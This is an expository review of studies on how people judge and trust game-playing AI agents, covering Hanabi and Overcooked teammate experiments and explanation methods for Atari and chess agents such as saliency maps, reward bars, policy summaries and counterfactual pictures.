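In the 2025 Hanabi study, people gave some of their highest teamwork ratings to learned agents trained by off-belief learning. The simplest of these agents relies on the literal content of hints and the state of the game, with no private code. The next assumes that its partner plays this way, and each later version assumes that its partner plays like the version before it. Siu and colleagues (2025) take these ratings as proof that people can prefer learned teammates to rule-based ones. The ratings also suggest that the trouble with other learned agents came from their conventions rather than from learning itself. However, the off-belief agents also made few obvious errors, which may have helped their ratings.

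The same study describes Other-Play's rating as low but also as comparable with SmartBot's, so it does not clearly reproduce the strong preference for SmartBot that players showed in 2021.

Adapting to a partner also seems to help. In Overcooked, another game common in this research, two cooks share a kitchen and prepare and deliver soups. *CooT* (2025) presents an agent that adjusts to its partner over successive rounds. Of 36 people who played eight rounds with each of several agents, 18 named it their favourite. Players often remarked that its coordination improved as they played. It also performed best, so its popularity does not show that people would choose an adaptable partner over a more effective one.

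McDonald and Gonzalez instead let people direct their Overcooked agent. The agent receives three extra numbers as input, one each for putting onions in the pot, filling a dish and delivering it. In training, a positive number adds a reward whenever the agent does that task, and a negative number adds a penalty. A player can later set each task to "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage", and so does not have to guess who will deliver the soup. People found the agent more effective and more enjoyable when they could direct it.

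Trust is different from effectiveness and enjoyment, and someone may choose a partner because it is fun to play with. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses a more specific questionnaire for Overcooked, with separate questions on whether the agent was consistent, was human-like, got in the player's way or was frustrating. Researchers can use the separate answers to check whether people find an unfamiliar partner frustrating even when it does not obstruct them.

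### Deferring to a partner one cannot judge

Unfamiliar behaviour can also lead people to give a system too much credit. Someone who knows little about a task can't easily tell a bad move from a good one that is beyond their skill. If they have heard that the system is strong, they may assume that the move is good and that they have failed to understand it.

The novices in the 2021 Hanabi experiment may have reasoned this way. They rated Other-Play and SmartBot about the same, while experienced players were more likely to say an agent was playing poorly. But this is weak evidence of deference, because there were only ten novices, nobody had told the players that either agent was an expert, and Siu and colleagues (2021) recorded opinions rather than whether novices followed the agents' hints more readily.

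Judged by final score alone, the novices' ratings were better calibrated than the experts', because the two agents produced similar scores. By that standard, the three players who reached 24 with Other-Play and still strongly preferred SmartBot seem to have undertrusted Other-Play. But players also have to decide what to do next, so it is reasonable for them to prefer a partner whose hints make sense. The experts could see a real fault in the teamwork that the final score did not reveal.

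The missile game suggests that people will rely heavily on an accurate agent even when they cannot foresee its errors. Players aimed for less than 11 seconds per round with the accurate agent whose errors were random, compared with 25 seconds when they played alone. This was sensible, since the agent hit about 70 per cent of missiles by itself and the players hit 64 per cent without help. Together they reached 72 per cent, hardly more than the agent alone, whereas players reached 82 per cent with the agent whose errors were consistent. A person who defers to a good system gets roughly its average performance, but they can only do much better if they know when it is likely to be wrong.

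These players could at least judge how well the agent was doing by watching the missiles explode. Daronnat and colleagues cite an experiment on X-ray luggage screening in which participants judged the reliability of poor agents more accurately than that of good ones. They also cite a study of coordination problems in which agents that were up to 30 per cent less accurate could improve the team's results, because people who expected mistakes were less likely to become complacent.

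## Explaining single decisions to observers

In the missile game, people benefited more from an accurate agent when they could anticipate its errors. Explanations of individual decisions might help people anticipate the errors of agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. For agents that play from the screen image, the usual explanation is a saliency map. A map of one moment in Ms. Pac-Man might mark a ghost and a row of dots as important to the agent's decision and leave the rest of the maze blank. The map doesn't explain why the ghost and the dots mattered, so observers have to work that out themselves.

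### How researchers make saliency maps

Early studies of Atari agents mostly used gradients. The gradient of a Q-value is the rate at which it changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter:

w = ∂Q(s, a) / ∂s

A gradient map shows how strongly the Q-value of the agent's preferred action responds to a small change in each pixel's brightness. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the Q-value from 5.00 to 5.02, its gradient is 2. A computer can calculate these numbers quickly, but a slightly brighter pixel means nothing in the game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found the maps hard to interpret. They think this is because changing a picture in the direction of the gradient tends to produce pictures that the game would never show.

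Their own method blurs one small region at a time and measures how much the agent's output changes:

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

S = ½ · Σ (u(I) − u(I′))²

I is the current frame and A is a blurred copy of it. M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades towards 0 around it, so I′ is the original frame with one blurred patch. The vector u holds the scores that the network gives the possible actions before converting them into probabilities, and the sum runs over all the actions. Suppose three actions have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes these to 1.4, 1.2 and 0.5. The saliency of that region is ½ × (0.36 + 0.04 + 0) = 0.20. The researchers repeat this for points five pixels apart to make a map. They make a second map in the same way from the agent's estimate of the situation's value.

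Blurring the ball makes the agent less certain of the ball's position, whereas covering it with a grey square would add a new object to the picture. However, squaring the differences removes their sign, so observers can't tell from the map whether an object attracts or repels the agent.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, keep the sign and work with whole objects. Their program finds each object by sliding a small picture of it across the screen until it matches. It then paints the object over with the background colour and runs the network again:

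w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

A positive w means the agent predicts more reward with the object there, and a negative w means it predicts less. In this example, which uses invented numbers, Ms. Pac-Man can go down towards some dots, left towards a cherry or right towards a ghost, while another ghost chases her from behind.

| Object removed | Q(down) | Q(left) | Q(right) | w for "down" |
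|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | – |
| Dots below | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 |
| Cherry on the left | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Ghost on the right | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Ghost behind her | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 | −0.6 |

Ms. Pac-Man goes down, and the saliency map marks the dots most strongly. This is a fair explanation, because without the dots she would have gone left. The map also marks the ghost behind her, although removing that ghost raises all three Q-values equally and so doesn't change her direction. It doesn't mark the ghost on the right, although without that ghost she would have gone right. The method measures what makes the chosen action valuable, which may differ from what made the agent choose it over the others.

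### What researchers have found with maps

Saliency maps have helped researchers notice things they had missed. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell from watching whether their Space Invaders agent fired at dense groups of aliens or aimed at particular ones. The maps suggested that it aimed, because a single alien became salient before each shot. Some of their weaker Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track how the corridors changed as Ms. Pac-Man ate the dots, and to ignore the ghosts. The researchers then checked the rewards and found no penalty for being caught by a ghost, so the agent had little reason to learn that getting caught is bad, as a person would know.

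They also tested whether maps help other people spot an agent that plays well for the wrong reason. They trained agents to copy a strong expert agent and added a few "hint" pixels at the top of each picture that showed the expert's most likely action. Control agents had the same training but with random hints, so they had to learn from the game itself. Both kinds reached human scores or better, and the researchers could not tell them apart by their play.

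Thirty-one students watched a control agent and an agent that relied on hint pixels play Breakout, first without maps and then with them. Without maps, 35.5 per cent said the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 48.4 per cent chose the agent that relied on hints. With maps, 58.1 per cent chose the control agent and 25.8 per cent the other. Everyone saw the maps second, so some students might have changed their minds on a second viewing even without the maps, but in their comments they generally gave the hint pixels as the reason.

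This case was easy because the hints lay outside the game and were clearly not something a player should watch. Reliance on an object that belongs in the game, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong, is much harder to notice.

### The Ms. Pac-Man experiments

Lewis and colleagues expected saliency maps to help with trust because the maps give observers information about an agent's process. They argue that people can predict an automatic weapon's behaviour better from a display of how close its targets are than from an assurance that it is 90 per cent effective. A saliency map is similar to the display because it shows which inputs the system used.

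To test this, they gave 40 students in a human factors class two tasks using maps made by removing objects. The agent was a version of the deep Q-network that received the positions of recognised objects as well as the screen. The team first reported these results in the paper by Iyer and colleagues.

In the matching task, the students twice watched a five-second clip that ended just after Ms. Pac-Man had made an important move. They then saw three frames of a saliency map and had to say whether these came from the same clip. In half of the 20 trials they came from another clip, in which Ms. Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so her location did not reveal the answer. Students were right 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They improved from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second.

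The researchers also combined the students' answers by counting how many of the 40 had said "match" in each trial. This count gave an area under the curve of 0.81, which means that a randomly chosen matching trial had more votes than a randomly chosen non-matching one about 81 per cent of the time. The maps therefore contained usable information about the clips, although individual students often failed to extract it.

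The prediction task is closer to what a teammate or supervisor has to do. Each of its ten clips stopped just before an important move, and the students had to say which way Ms. Pac-Man would go. After each clip, half the students saw three screenshots from the end of it, and the other half saw the three corresponding maps. The group with maps was right 58.0 per cent of the time and the group with screenshots 56.5 per cent, not a significant difference.

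This result for the maps is disappointing because the method calculates each one for the action the agent currently rates highest, so in principle the last map contained a clue to the answer.

The averages hide large differences between trials. In trial 9, Ms. Pac-Man was moving down and could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. Of the students who saw screenshots, 75 per cent predicted that she would turn left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. Of those who saw maps, on which the dots below were dark, 60 per cent correctly predicted that she would continue down towards the dots. Iyer and colleagues had scaled the rewards rather than clipping them, so clipping, which can make a dot count for as much as a cherry, does not explain her choice.

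The screenshot group reasoned as a human player would, but in this case the agent's values were different. Maps should be most useful in this kind of situation. Participants also predicted better with maps in trial 3, but better with screenshots in trial 2. The p-values for these three trials were between 0.007 and 0.027, all above 0.005, a strict threshold for comparing ten trials. It is fairly clear that the effect of maps varied with the situation, but much less clear in which situations they help.

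The two reports of the experiment interpret it differently. Iyer and colleagues emphasise that the maps did as well as the screenshots, even though the maps did not show the walls or make clear what each object was. They suggest that longer training might have improved the results, and that the two kinds of picture may complement each other. The second suggestion remains untested, because no group in the prediction task saw screenshots and maps side by side. Lewis and colleagues, writing two years later, conclude that students who explained the agent's moves by its supposed desires predicted them no better than chance. However, their figures compare the two groups with each other, and chance performance is hard to estimate because the number of open directions depended on the walls.

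### Turning maps into sentences

People usually explain actions by their purpose. According to Lewis and colleagues, people would rather hear that a robot turned left to avoid a collision than that the turn improved its long-term chances of reaching a goal, even if both are true. So the researchers wrote a program that turns each map into a sentence such as "The Pac-Man moves up to eat the dot above her."

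The program follows rules based on how people think about the game. It considers only objects near Ms. Pac-Man and ranks them by importance, with ghosts first and dots last. It then checks whether her move takes her toward good objects and away from dangerous ones, as expected, and fills in a sentence template. Many situations did not fit the rules, so the researchers also trained a neural network on the program's sentences to explain a wider range of moves.

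Seventeen people did the matching and prediction tasks using sentences from the rule-based program. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the earlier students, who had maps. Because the group was small and the comparison relied on data from an earlier experiment, only a large difference was likely to be detected.

In a separate online survey with 150 usable responses, people rated their satisfaction with explanations on a scale from 1 to 7. The rule-based sentences averaged 5.11, compared with 4.89 for maps, and the network's sentences averaged 5.08, compared with 4.93 for maps. The differences are statistically significant but small, and the people who rated a sentence also saw the screenshot and the map, so they had more information.

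Explanations that satisfy observers without helping them predict the agent's moves are risky, because if they raise people's trust, they make it less well calibrated. Lewis and colleagues did not measure trust in these experiments. The sentences describe the agent as if it had a human player's reasons, but those reasons come partly from rules the researchers wrote. An observer who reads that Ms. Pac-Man went up to eat a dot will probably expect her to behave like someone who wants dots.

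### Showing expected rewards by type

A Q-value is a total, and designers can build an agent that calculates its parts separately. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, did this for a simple strategy game in which a tank has to attack an object in one of four quarters of a map. The agent had a separate network for each of six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and added up the results:

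Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Each part of the Q-value appears on the screen as a bar. Suppose attacking one fort has a Q-value of 70 and attacking another has 60. The bars for the first fort might show that the agent expects to gain 100 points from destroying it and lose 30 from damage to friendly towns. Those for the second might show a gain of 60 points and no such loss. An observer who saw only the totals would not know that the agent chose the first fort despite expecting to damage friendly towns. Unlike a saliency map, the bars come directly from the numbers the agent uses to choose.

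The researchers divided 124 students with no background in AI into four groups. One group saw only the game, and the others saw it with saliency maps, reward bars, or both. The researchers produced the saliency maps by making changes that matter in the game, such as turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30 per cent. At each of 14 decisions, the students predicted the agent's target before they saw its choice and the explanation. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

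Only the group that saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. This does not show that people need both, because the group that saw both may have done only slightly better than the groups that saw one. A comparison of everyone who saw bars with everyone who did not found a significant effect (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps gave weaker evidence of an effect (p = 0.086).

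The two displays also helped people notice different things. Of the 15 students who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps. Eight students, all of whom had seen bars, noticed that the agent expected penalties for attacking friendly objects even when it was about to attack an enemy. This error was hard to see in the agent's behaviour and was left over from training. The agent had sometimes chosen targets at random while learning, and its learning method included the penalties for those random attacks in its estimates. After training it no longer attacked at random, but the estimates stayed the same.

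The students' predictions did not become more accurate over the 14 decisions, and when the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In one case, 77 per cent of the students failed to predict that the agent would attack an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting a friend. Explanations of earlier decisions had not prepared them for unfamiliar ones, where an operator is most likely to mistake a sound choice for a blunder.

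Explanations also took time and sometimes seemed to make predictions worse. At three decisions, the students who saw both displays made the worst predictions, and those who saw neither made the best. One student who saw neither correctly predicted an attack simply because the target had the least health. Students with both displays tried to take everything into account, and some complained that they could not find the main factor. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At four other decisions, at least 75 per cent of the students without explanations predicted correctly. Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations on request, which would spare people who don't need them, though someone who is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar choice may not think to ask.

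### Testing the stories people tell from maps

Researchers who use saliency maps can misread them as easily as students can. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned or why it behaved as it did. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

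One objection to saliency maps is that they record what happens when somebody changes pixels, whereas the explanations people draw from them are about objects and intentions. Many explanations can fit the same bright patch. Blurring or masking part of a picture may also produce an image the game could never display, and nobody knows whether the network's response to that image is good evidence of how it plays normally.

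Atrey and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state each explanation as a claim that could turn out to be false, covering what the agent has learned if certain objects are salient and what it does as a result. They then test the claim by moving objects around in modified versions of Atari games and checking whether the saliency maps change as the explanation predicts.

The researchers first tested the tunnel in Breakout. Saliency maps often mark the gap in the bricks, which seems to confirm that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the marking should move with the gap when the whole wall of bricks shifts sideways. Instead, it became weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. It also changed when the researchers moved the ball and paddle to the other side. The agent may still have learned to aim at tunnels in the places where it usually makes them, but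 it had not learned the general idea of a tunnel that a person would assume it had.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. The researchers suspected that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. They changed the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it at one number or making it count down from 3,000. The agent played worse, by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward were between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps had correctly identified an odd influence on the agent's play, but they did not show how the agent used the score or which changes would do the most harm.

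The researchers also expected enemies in Amidar to become more salient as they approached the player, and thought they saw this happen. Such a pattern would suggest that the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. But when they measured it over 1,000 frames, they found no consistent relation between distance and saliency. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect either.

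Atrey and colleagues conclude, as Guo and colleagues later did, that maps can suggest explanations but not confirm them. Atrey's team tested only one learning algorithm on two games, so the results don't show how often such explanations fail in general. But their argument doesn't depend on the failure rate, because a supervisor who has only the map cannot tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one and will rarely be able to rearrange the situation to find out.

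### More specific maps

One answer is to make better saliency maps. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019), which appeared in the same month as the critique, addresses the problem of the ghost behind Ms. Pac-Man. In one of its chess examples, the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Older methods mark White's queen as important, although it has no part in the plan, because removing it makes every move worse.

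Their method, called SARFA, asks whether removing a piece makes the chosen move less attractive compared with the others. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q)

The drop in the chosen move's share after the removal is written Δp. The method also measures how much the removal changes the relative values of the other moves. This quantity, D, is zero if they stay the same. The saliency of the piece combines the two:

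K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2 · K · Δp / (K + Δp)

S is high only if Δp and K are both high, meaning that removing the object lowers the chosen move's share but leaves the other moves in much the same proportion to each other. In the Ms. Pac-Man example, removing the dots lowers the share of "down" from 0.57 to 0.23 and does not change how the other two directions compare, so the dots have a saliency of 0.51. The ghost behind her gets 0, since removing it changes no shares. The ghost on the right gets 0.37, because removing it lowers the share of "down" by 0.27 but also changes how "left" and "right" compare, which reduces its saliency. Someone who wants to know why she didn't go right might consider this ghost the most important object on the screen.

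To test the maps, the researchers gave 40 fairly strong chess players 15 puzzles, with or without a map of Stockfish's solution.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.5 |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.0 |
| Blur method (Greydanus and colleagues) | 40.84% | 71.0 |
| Object method (Iyer and colleagues) | 24.60% | 102.3 |

A poor map was much worse than no map. Puri and colleagues write that the object method was marginally better than no map, but by their own figures it was worse. SARFA clearly helped, though mostly as a hint, because each puzzle had one correct move, already found by Stockfish, and the map highlighted the pieces involved. An observer of an unfamiliar agent does not know whether its move is correct, and the experiment did not test whether SARFA would help them judge this.

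Puri and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It removes one piece at a time, so it can miss pieces that matter only in combination. It also cannot mark an empty square, even if the move depends on that square being empty. This would be a serious gap in Go, where the purpose of a move may lie in a part of the board where nobody has played yet.

### Checking maps against the agent

A saliency map that helps people may still misrepresent the agent. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, warn that user studies may measure only how convincing maps look. They also note that Atrey and colleagues still relied on people inspecting maps by eye to form and test hypotheses. They wanted tests that a computer could run on thousands of images, and applied such tests to five saliency methods using agents for four Atari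 games.

One test replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer that outputs the Q-values. A saliency map that reflects what the agent has learned should then change completely. Maps from the original blur method changed less than they should have when the output layer was random. Covering regions in black instead of blurring them produced maps that depended more on what that layer had learned.

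Another test starts with a fully obscured picture and uncovers it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels the map marks as most important. If the map is right, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. Huber and colleagues measured this separately for the value of the whole situation and for the advantage of the chosen action over the others. The methods performed quite differently on the two measures, so the best method depends on whether a person wants the value or the advantage explained. An observer who doesn't know which one a map explains could mistake a general danger for the reason behind a particular move.

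These tests can rule out a bad method, but a person still has to interpret any saliency map that passes them. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers in 2025 still used saliency maps mainly for exploration, and only two earlier studies had used them for systematic measurement.

### Recognising what an agent wants

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of single moments and had to identify the agent's goal. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

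| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |

When people were shown the maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For the agent that was trying to lose a life, the most common answer was that it was trying to get dots. Towers and colleagues point out that a map can help only if the features people consider important for a goal are the ones the network uses. People interpreted the maps by what they would have looked at themselves, and these agents had learned something different. The task was a difficult test for the maps because SARFA explains a single action, not a long-term goal, but people who see a map in practice are likely to infer goals from it too.

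The display of expected rewards helped mainly with one of the four goals. It showed negative values only for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, so people could recognise that agent from the minus sign, and they did so about half the time. For the other three goals, they did little better than guessing.

People were often highly overconfident, and their accuracy was unrelated to how easy they found an explanation to use or understand. With the sentences about the next action, more confident answers were less likely to be right. Accuracy rose steadily with confidence only with the videos. A video shows what the agent goes on to do, while observers who see a map of a single moment have to guess it.

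## Explaining whole strategies to observers

A strategy involves many decisions, so explaining one decision reveals only a small part of the strategy. Someone who knows why a Pac-Man agent turned left at one junction may still not know what it does when ghosts corner it, or whether it would give up a pill to stay alive.

### What an expert would need to know

Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Level Explainability*, argue that experts need explanations of a strategy in the terms of their own field. They object to the common view that a good explanation is one that helps people predict the agent's actions. This view assumes that the expert understands the problem perfectly and can easily tell which action is right. That is not a safe assumption when a strategy goes beyond what people know. They write that making AlphaGo's move 37 predictable is "a far greater challenge" than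 the usual examples.

Their proposal borrows from scenario planning, a method of preparing for several possible futures. An explanation should give the expert:

- a projection of what is likely to happen, including what competitors will do
- answers to "what if" questions about changed circumstances
- the risks that come from chance or from other people's behaviour
- a measure of how well the system's model fits the situation, with a warning if the situation is unlike those it has learned from

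Explaining the strategy behind move 37, a shoulder hit, might mean showing observers the likely continuations, how much the stone would help AlphaGo if Lee Sedol played elsewhere, and how often the plan would fail. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning covers very little of this.

Some researchers explain a complicated agent by training a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate it. Andrulis and colleagues doubt that such a model could capture a superhuman strategy. The simpler model may leave out the part that people had not discovered.

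*Domain-Level Explainability* is a position paper from the German company Aleph Alpha and the University of Duisburg-Essen, and reports no experiment. It does not resolve the problem that an expert who cannot judge a move may also be unable to judge a forecast that supports it. KataGo badly overestimated its chances in the games it lost to the ring attack, so a forecast from the same network would have shown a comfortable win. A useful warning about unfamiliar situations would have to come from something other than the agent's own estimate of success.

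Researchers have tested several ways of explaining strategies on people, though mostly with simple games and agents far weaker than AlphaGo.

### Policy summaries

Watching an agent for many hours would reveal most of its habits, but few people have the time, and much of what they saw would be routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, instead select a few short clips, much as a sports scout compiles a video of a player. Their program looks for situations where the choice of action matters most:

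I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The importance of situation s, written I(s), is the highest Q-value among the available actions minus the lowest. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is in an empty corridor, where going left has a Q-value of 41 and going right has 40. The importance is 1. If a ghost is close by, moving away might have a Q-value of 45 and moving towards it 5, which gives an importance of 40.

The program builds a summary as follows:

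1. The agent plays 50 games, and the program calculates the importance of every situation.
2. The program keeps the five most important situations it has found so far. A new one replaces the least important of the five if it scores higher.
3. It turns each into a clip of 40 successive situations, including ten that follow the important one.
4. It leaves a gap of 50 situations after each selection, so that the clips do not overlap.

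Amir and Amir tested this with three Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. The agents learned from seven hand-designed features of the game, without a deep network. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play for them, earning a 10-cent bonus if they picked the better agent. For comparison, they also saw summaries made from random clips and others made from the first clips of the agent's play.

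The odds of a correct choice were about 2.4 times as high with the selected clips as with random ones, and 12 times as high as with the first clips. The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir think this was because the strongest agent took more risks early on. Observers again mistook good but unfamiliar play for a weakness, and one participant predicted that the agent's "risky turns" would end its game sooner.

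Important situations often resemble one another, so a summary may show much the same thing five times. A second version of the program, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps only the more important of the two. In an experiment with 48 people, this helped most with the two weakest agents, which were hard to tell apart. Participants often mentioned having seen one of these agents get caught.

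People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, participants compared the middle agent with the best one more accurately when they saw selected clips than when they saw random ones, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary do not know what it leaves out.

The summary can also leave out the agent's blind spots, because importance is calculated from the agent's own Q-values. A badly trained agent may assign nearly equal values to a safe move and a fatal one, and the program will then rate the situation as unimportant. The formula is also poorly suited to games with many possible actions. In Go, almost every position allows some absurd move, so the gap between the best and worst moves is a poor measure of whether the choice was difficult.

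### Summaries of deep agents

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, adapted the method to deep Q-networks that play the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man. These agents had nine actions, some of which do the same thing in many situations. An agent may hardly ever try some actions, so their Q-values can be arbitrarily low. The researchers therefore used the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values. But if "left" and "up-left" both save Ms. Pac-Man from a ghost, their Q-values are almost equal and the method will miss a critical moment.

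The researchers trained three agents. One was rewarded according to the normal score, one was rewarded only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The researchers divided 133 people into four groups, which saw either random clips or clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without saliency maps. Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right answers and losing points for wrong ones. They then judged which agent in each pair played better.

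| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for naming important objects | Correct choice of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.5 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected | No | 2.5 | 70% |
| Selected | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Guessing would give the right agent half the time, so random clips alone barely helped participants choose. Selected clips significantly improved both results when shown without maps, but only the naming of objects when shown with them. The maps made no significant difference to either task, and most participants did not mention them when justifying their answers.

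Huber and colleagues (2021) treat the choice of agent as a measure of calibrated trust. By that measure, people who saw well-chosen examples of the agents' behaviour understood the agents better and had better-calibrated trust. But choosing the better of two agents for a bonus of a few cents is much less demanding than deciding whether either is good enough to rely on.

### Good moments and bad moments

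The clips in a summary can shape people's opinion of an agent as much as its ability does. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping on floating logs. They compared three agents. The first had settings chosen for good performance. The second could see cars from further away and crossed the road more cautiously. The third had been penalised so heavily for drowning that it would not enter the river.

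The analysis covered 77 people, who watched summaries of all three agents and marked where each needed more practice. The researchers compared these answers with where the agents had lost lives. In the table, 0 means a perfect match and 1 means the greatest possible mismatch.

| Clips in the summary | Well-tuned agent | Far-sighted agent | Agent that feared water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable moments | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
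| Difficult moments | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Half favourable, half difficult | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

Showing people favourable moments gave them an accurate picture of the well-tuned agent but hid the other agents' weaknesses. Showing difficult moments made the well-tuned agent look worse than it was. A mixture of common and rare situations worked best overall, perhaps because it showed people both how the agent usually played and what could go wrong.

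The measure partly explains the poor results for the agent that avoided water. This agent usually died when a car hit it near the grass strip before the river. An observer who correctly said that it needed practice on the river would have disagreed with the record of deaths, because the agent never entered the river and so could not drown there.

People were about equally confident whichever kind of summary they saw, including the misleading ones. They were least confident, and also judged poorly, when the summary contained one example of each kind of moment. A longer and more varied summary is therefore not always better, and people who have seen a misleading one may feel no need to ask for more.

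### Counterfactual pictures

A summary shows what an agent does but leaves observers to guess why. Suppose an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man does not take the shortest path to a pill. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have recognised the path. A counterfactual explanation shows observers an altered scene, such as the same moment without the ghost. If the agent takes the shortest path there, the ghost was probably the reason.

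Olson and colleagues applied counterfactual explanations to Atari agents in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019). They define a counterfactual state as the original situation with the smallest change that makes the agent choose a different action. In Space Invaders, for example, a small change to the screen might make an agent shoot instead of moving right.

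The researchers trained networks to draw such a picture because finding one by changing pixels at random would take far too long. One network learns a compact description of the screen that contains as little information as possible about the agent's action. A second network learns to redraw the screen from this description and the probability the agent gives each action. When the researchers supply probabilities that favour a different action, the second network draws a similar screen that should suit that action.

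Their later paper, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), describes a test in which people without machine learning expertise had to tell a normal Space Invaders agent from a flawed one that could not see the laser cannon at the bottom of the screen. Participants watched both agents with and without explanations, which were altered pictures of the game. The explanations helped them find the flawed agent, because they could notice that an object it couldn't see, and which therefore had no influence on its choices, never changed in the pictures. Learning what an agent is trying to achieve is harder, because people also have to understand how the changes affect its choice.

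Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, tried to produce pictures that would help with this. They sorted screens into groups according to the agent's action, then trained a network to convert a screen from one group into a screen from another. Similar methods can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the field behind it. The network, G, learns by reducing a loss with three parts:

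L = L(real) + λ₁ · L(action) + λ₂ · L(return)

L(real) penalises pictures that do not look like the game, according to another network that tries to detect fakes. L(action) penalises pictures that do not seem to lead to the requested action. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much weight the last two parts have. L(return) is the average size of this difference:

s − G(G(s, a′), a)

Here G converts screen s to suit the new action a′, then converts the result back to suit the original action a. The original screen is harder to recover if G has also moved the walls or removed an irrelevant pill, so the loss discourages such changes.

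The altered screens changed a Ms. Pac-Man agent's action as intended in 46 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 20 to 28 per cent for the earlier method. Because even the better method failed about half the time, some of the explanations that people later saw were probably false.

### Better understanding without better choices

Huber and colleagues (2023) tested the pictures on people, using three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One used the normal score, in which edible blue ghosts earn the most. Another earned points only for power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived. The researchers recruited 90 people and analysed the answers of 81. Everyone saw five situations that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had selected for each agent. One group saw only these, another also saw counterfactual pictures from the earlier method, and the third also saw pictures from the new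 method.

Participants first had to name the object that mattered most to each agent, for up to three points in total. The control group averaged 0.8 points and the group with the new pictures 1.65 (p = 0.001). The earlier method's group averaged 1.18, also better than the control group, although the researchers had expected that method's frequent failures to mislead people.

Excluding participants may have exaggerated the improvement. The analysis kept all 30 people in the control group but only 23 of the 30 who had the new pictures. One reason for exclusion was not looking at any of the pictures, which could not apply to the control group. The study may therefore have compared more attentive people with a group that still included inattentive ones.

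Participants then chose which agent should play for them to score the most points, and which to survive the longest. Neither kind of picture significantly improved these choices. The new pictures did not raise satisfaction. For the first task, a one-sided test of whether participants who saw them were more satisfied than the control group gave a p-value of 0.996, which suggests that they were less satisfied. Some complained about visual faults in the pictures, and the extra work of interpreting them may also have lowered their satisfaction.

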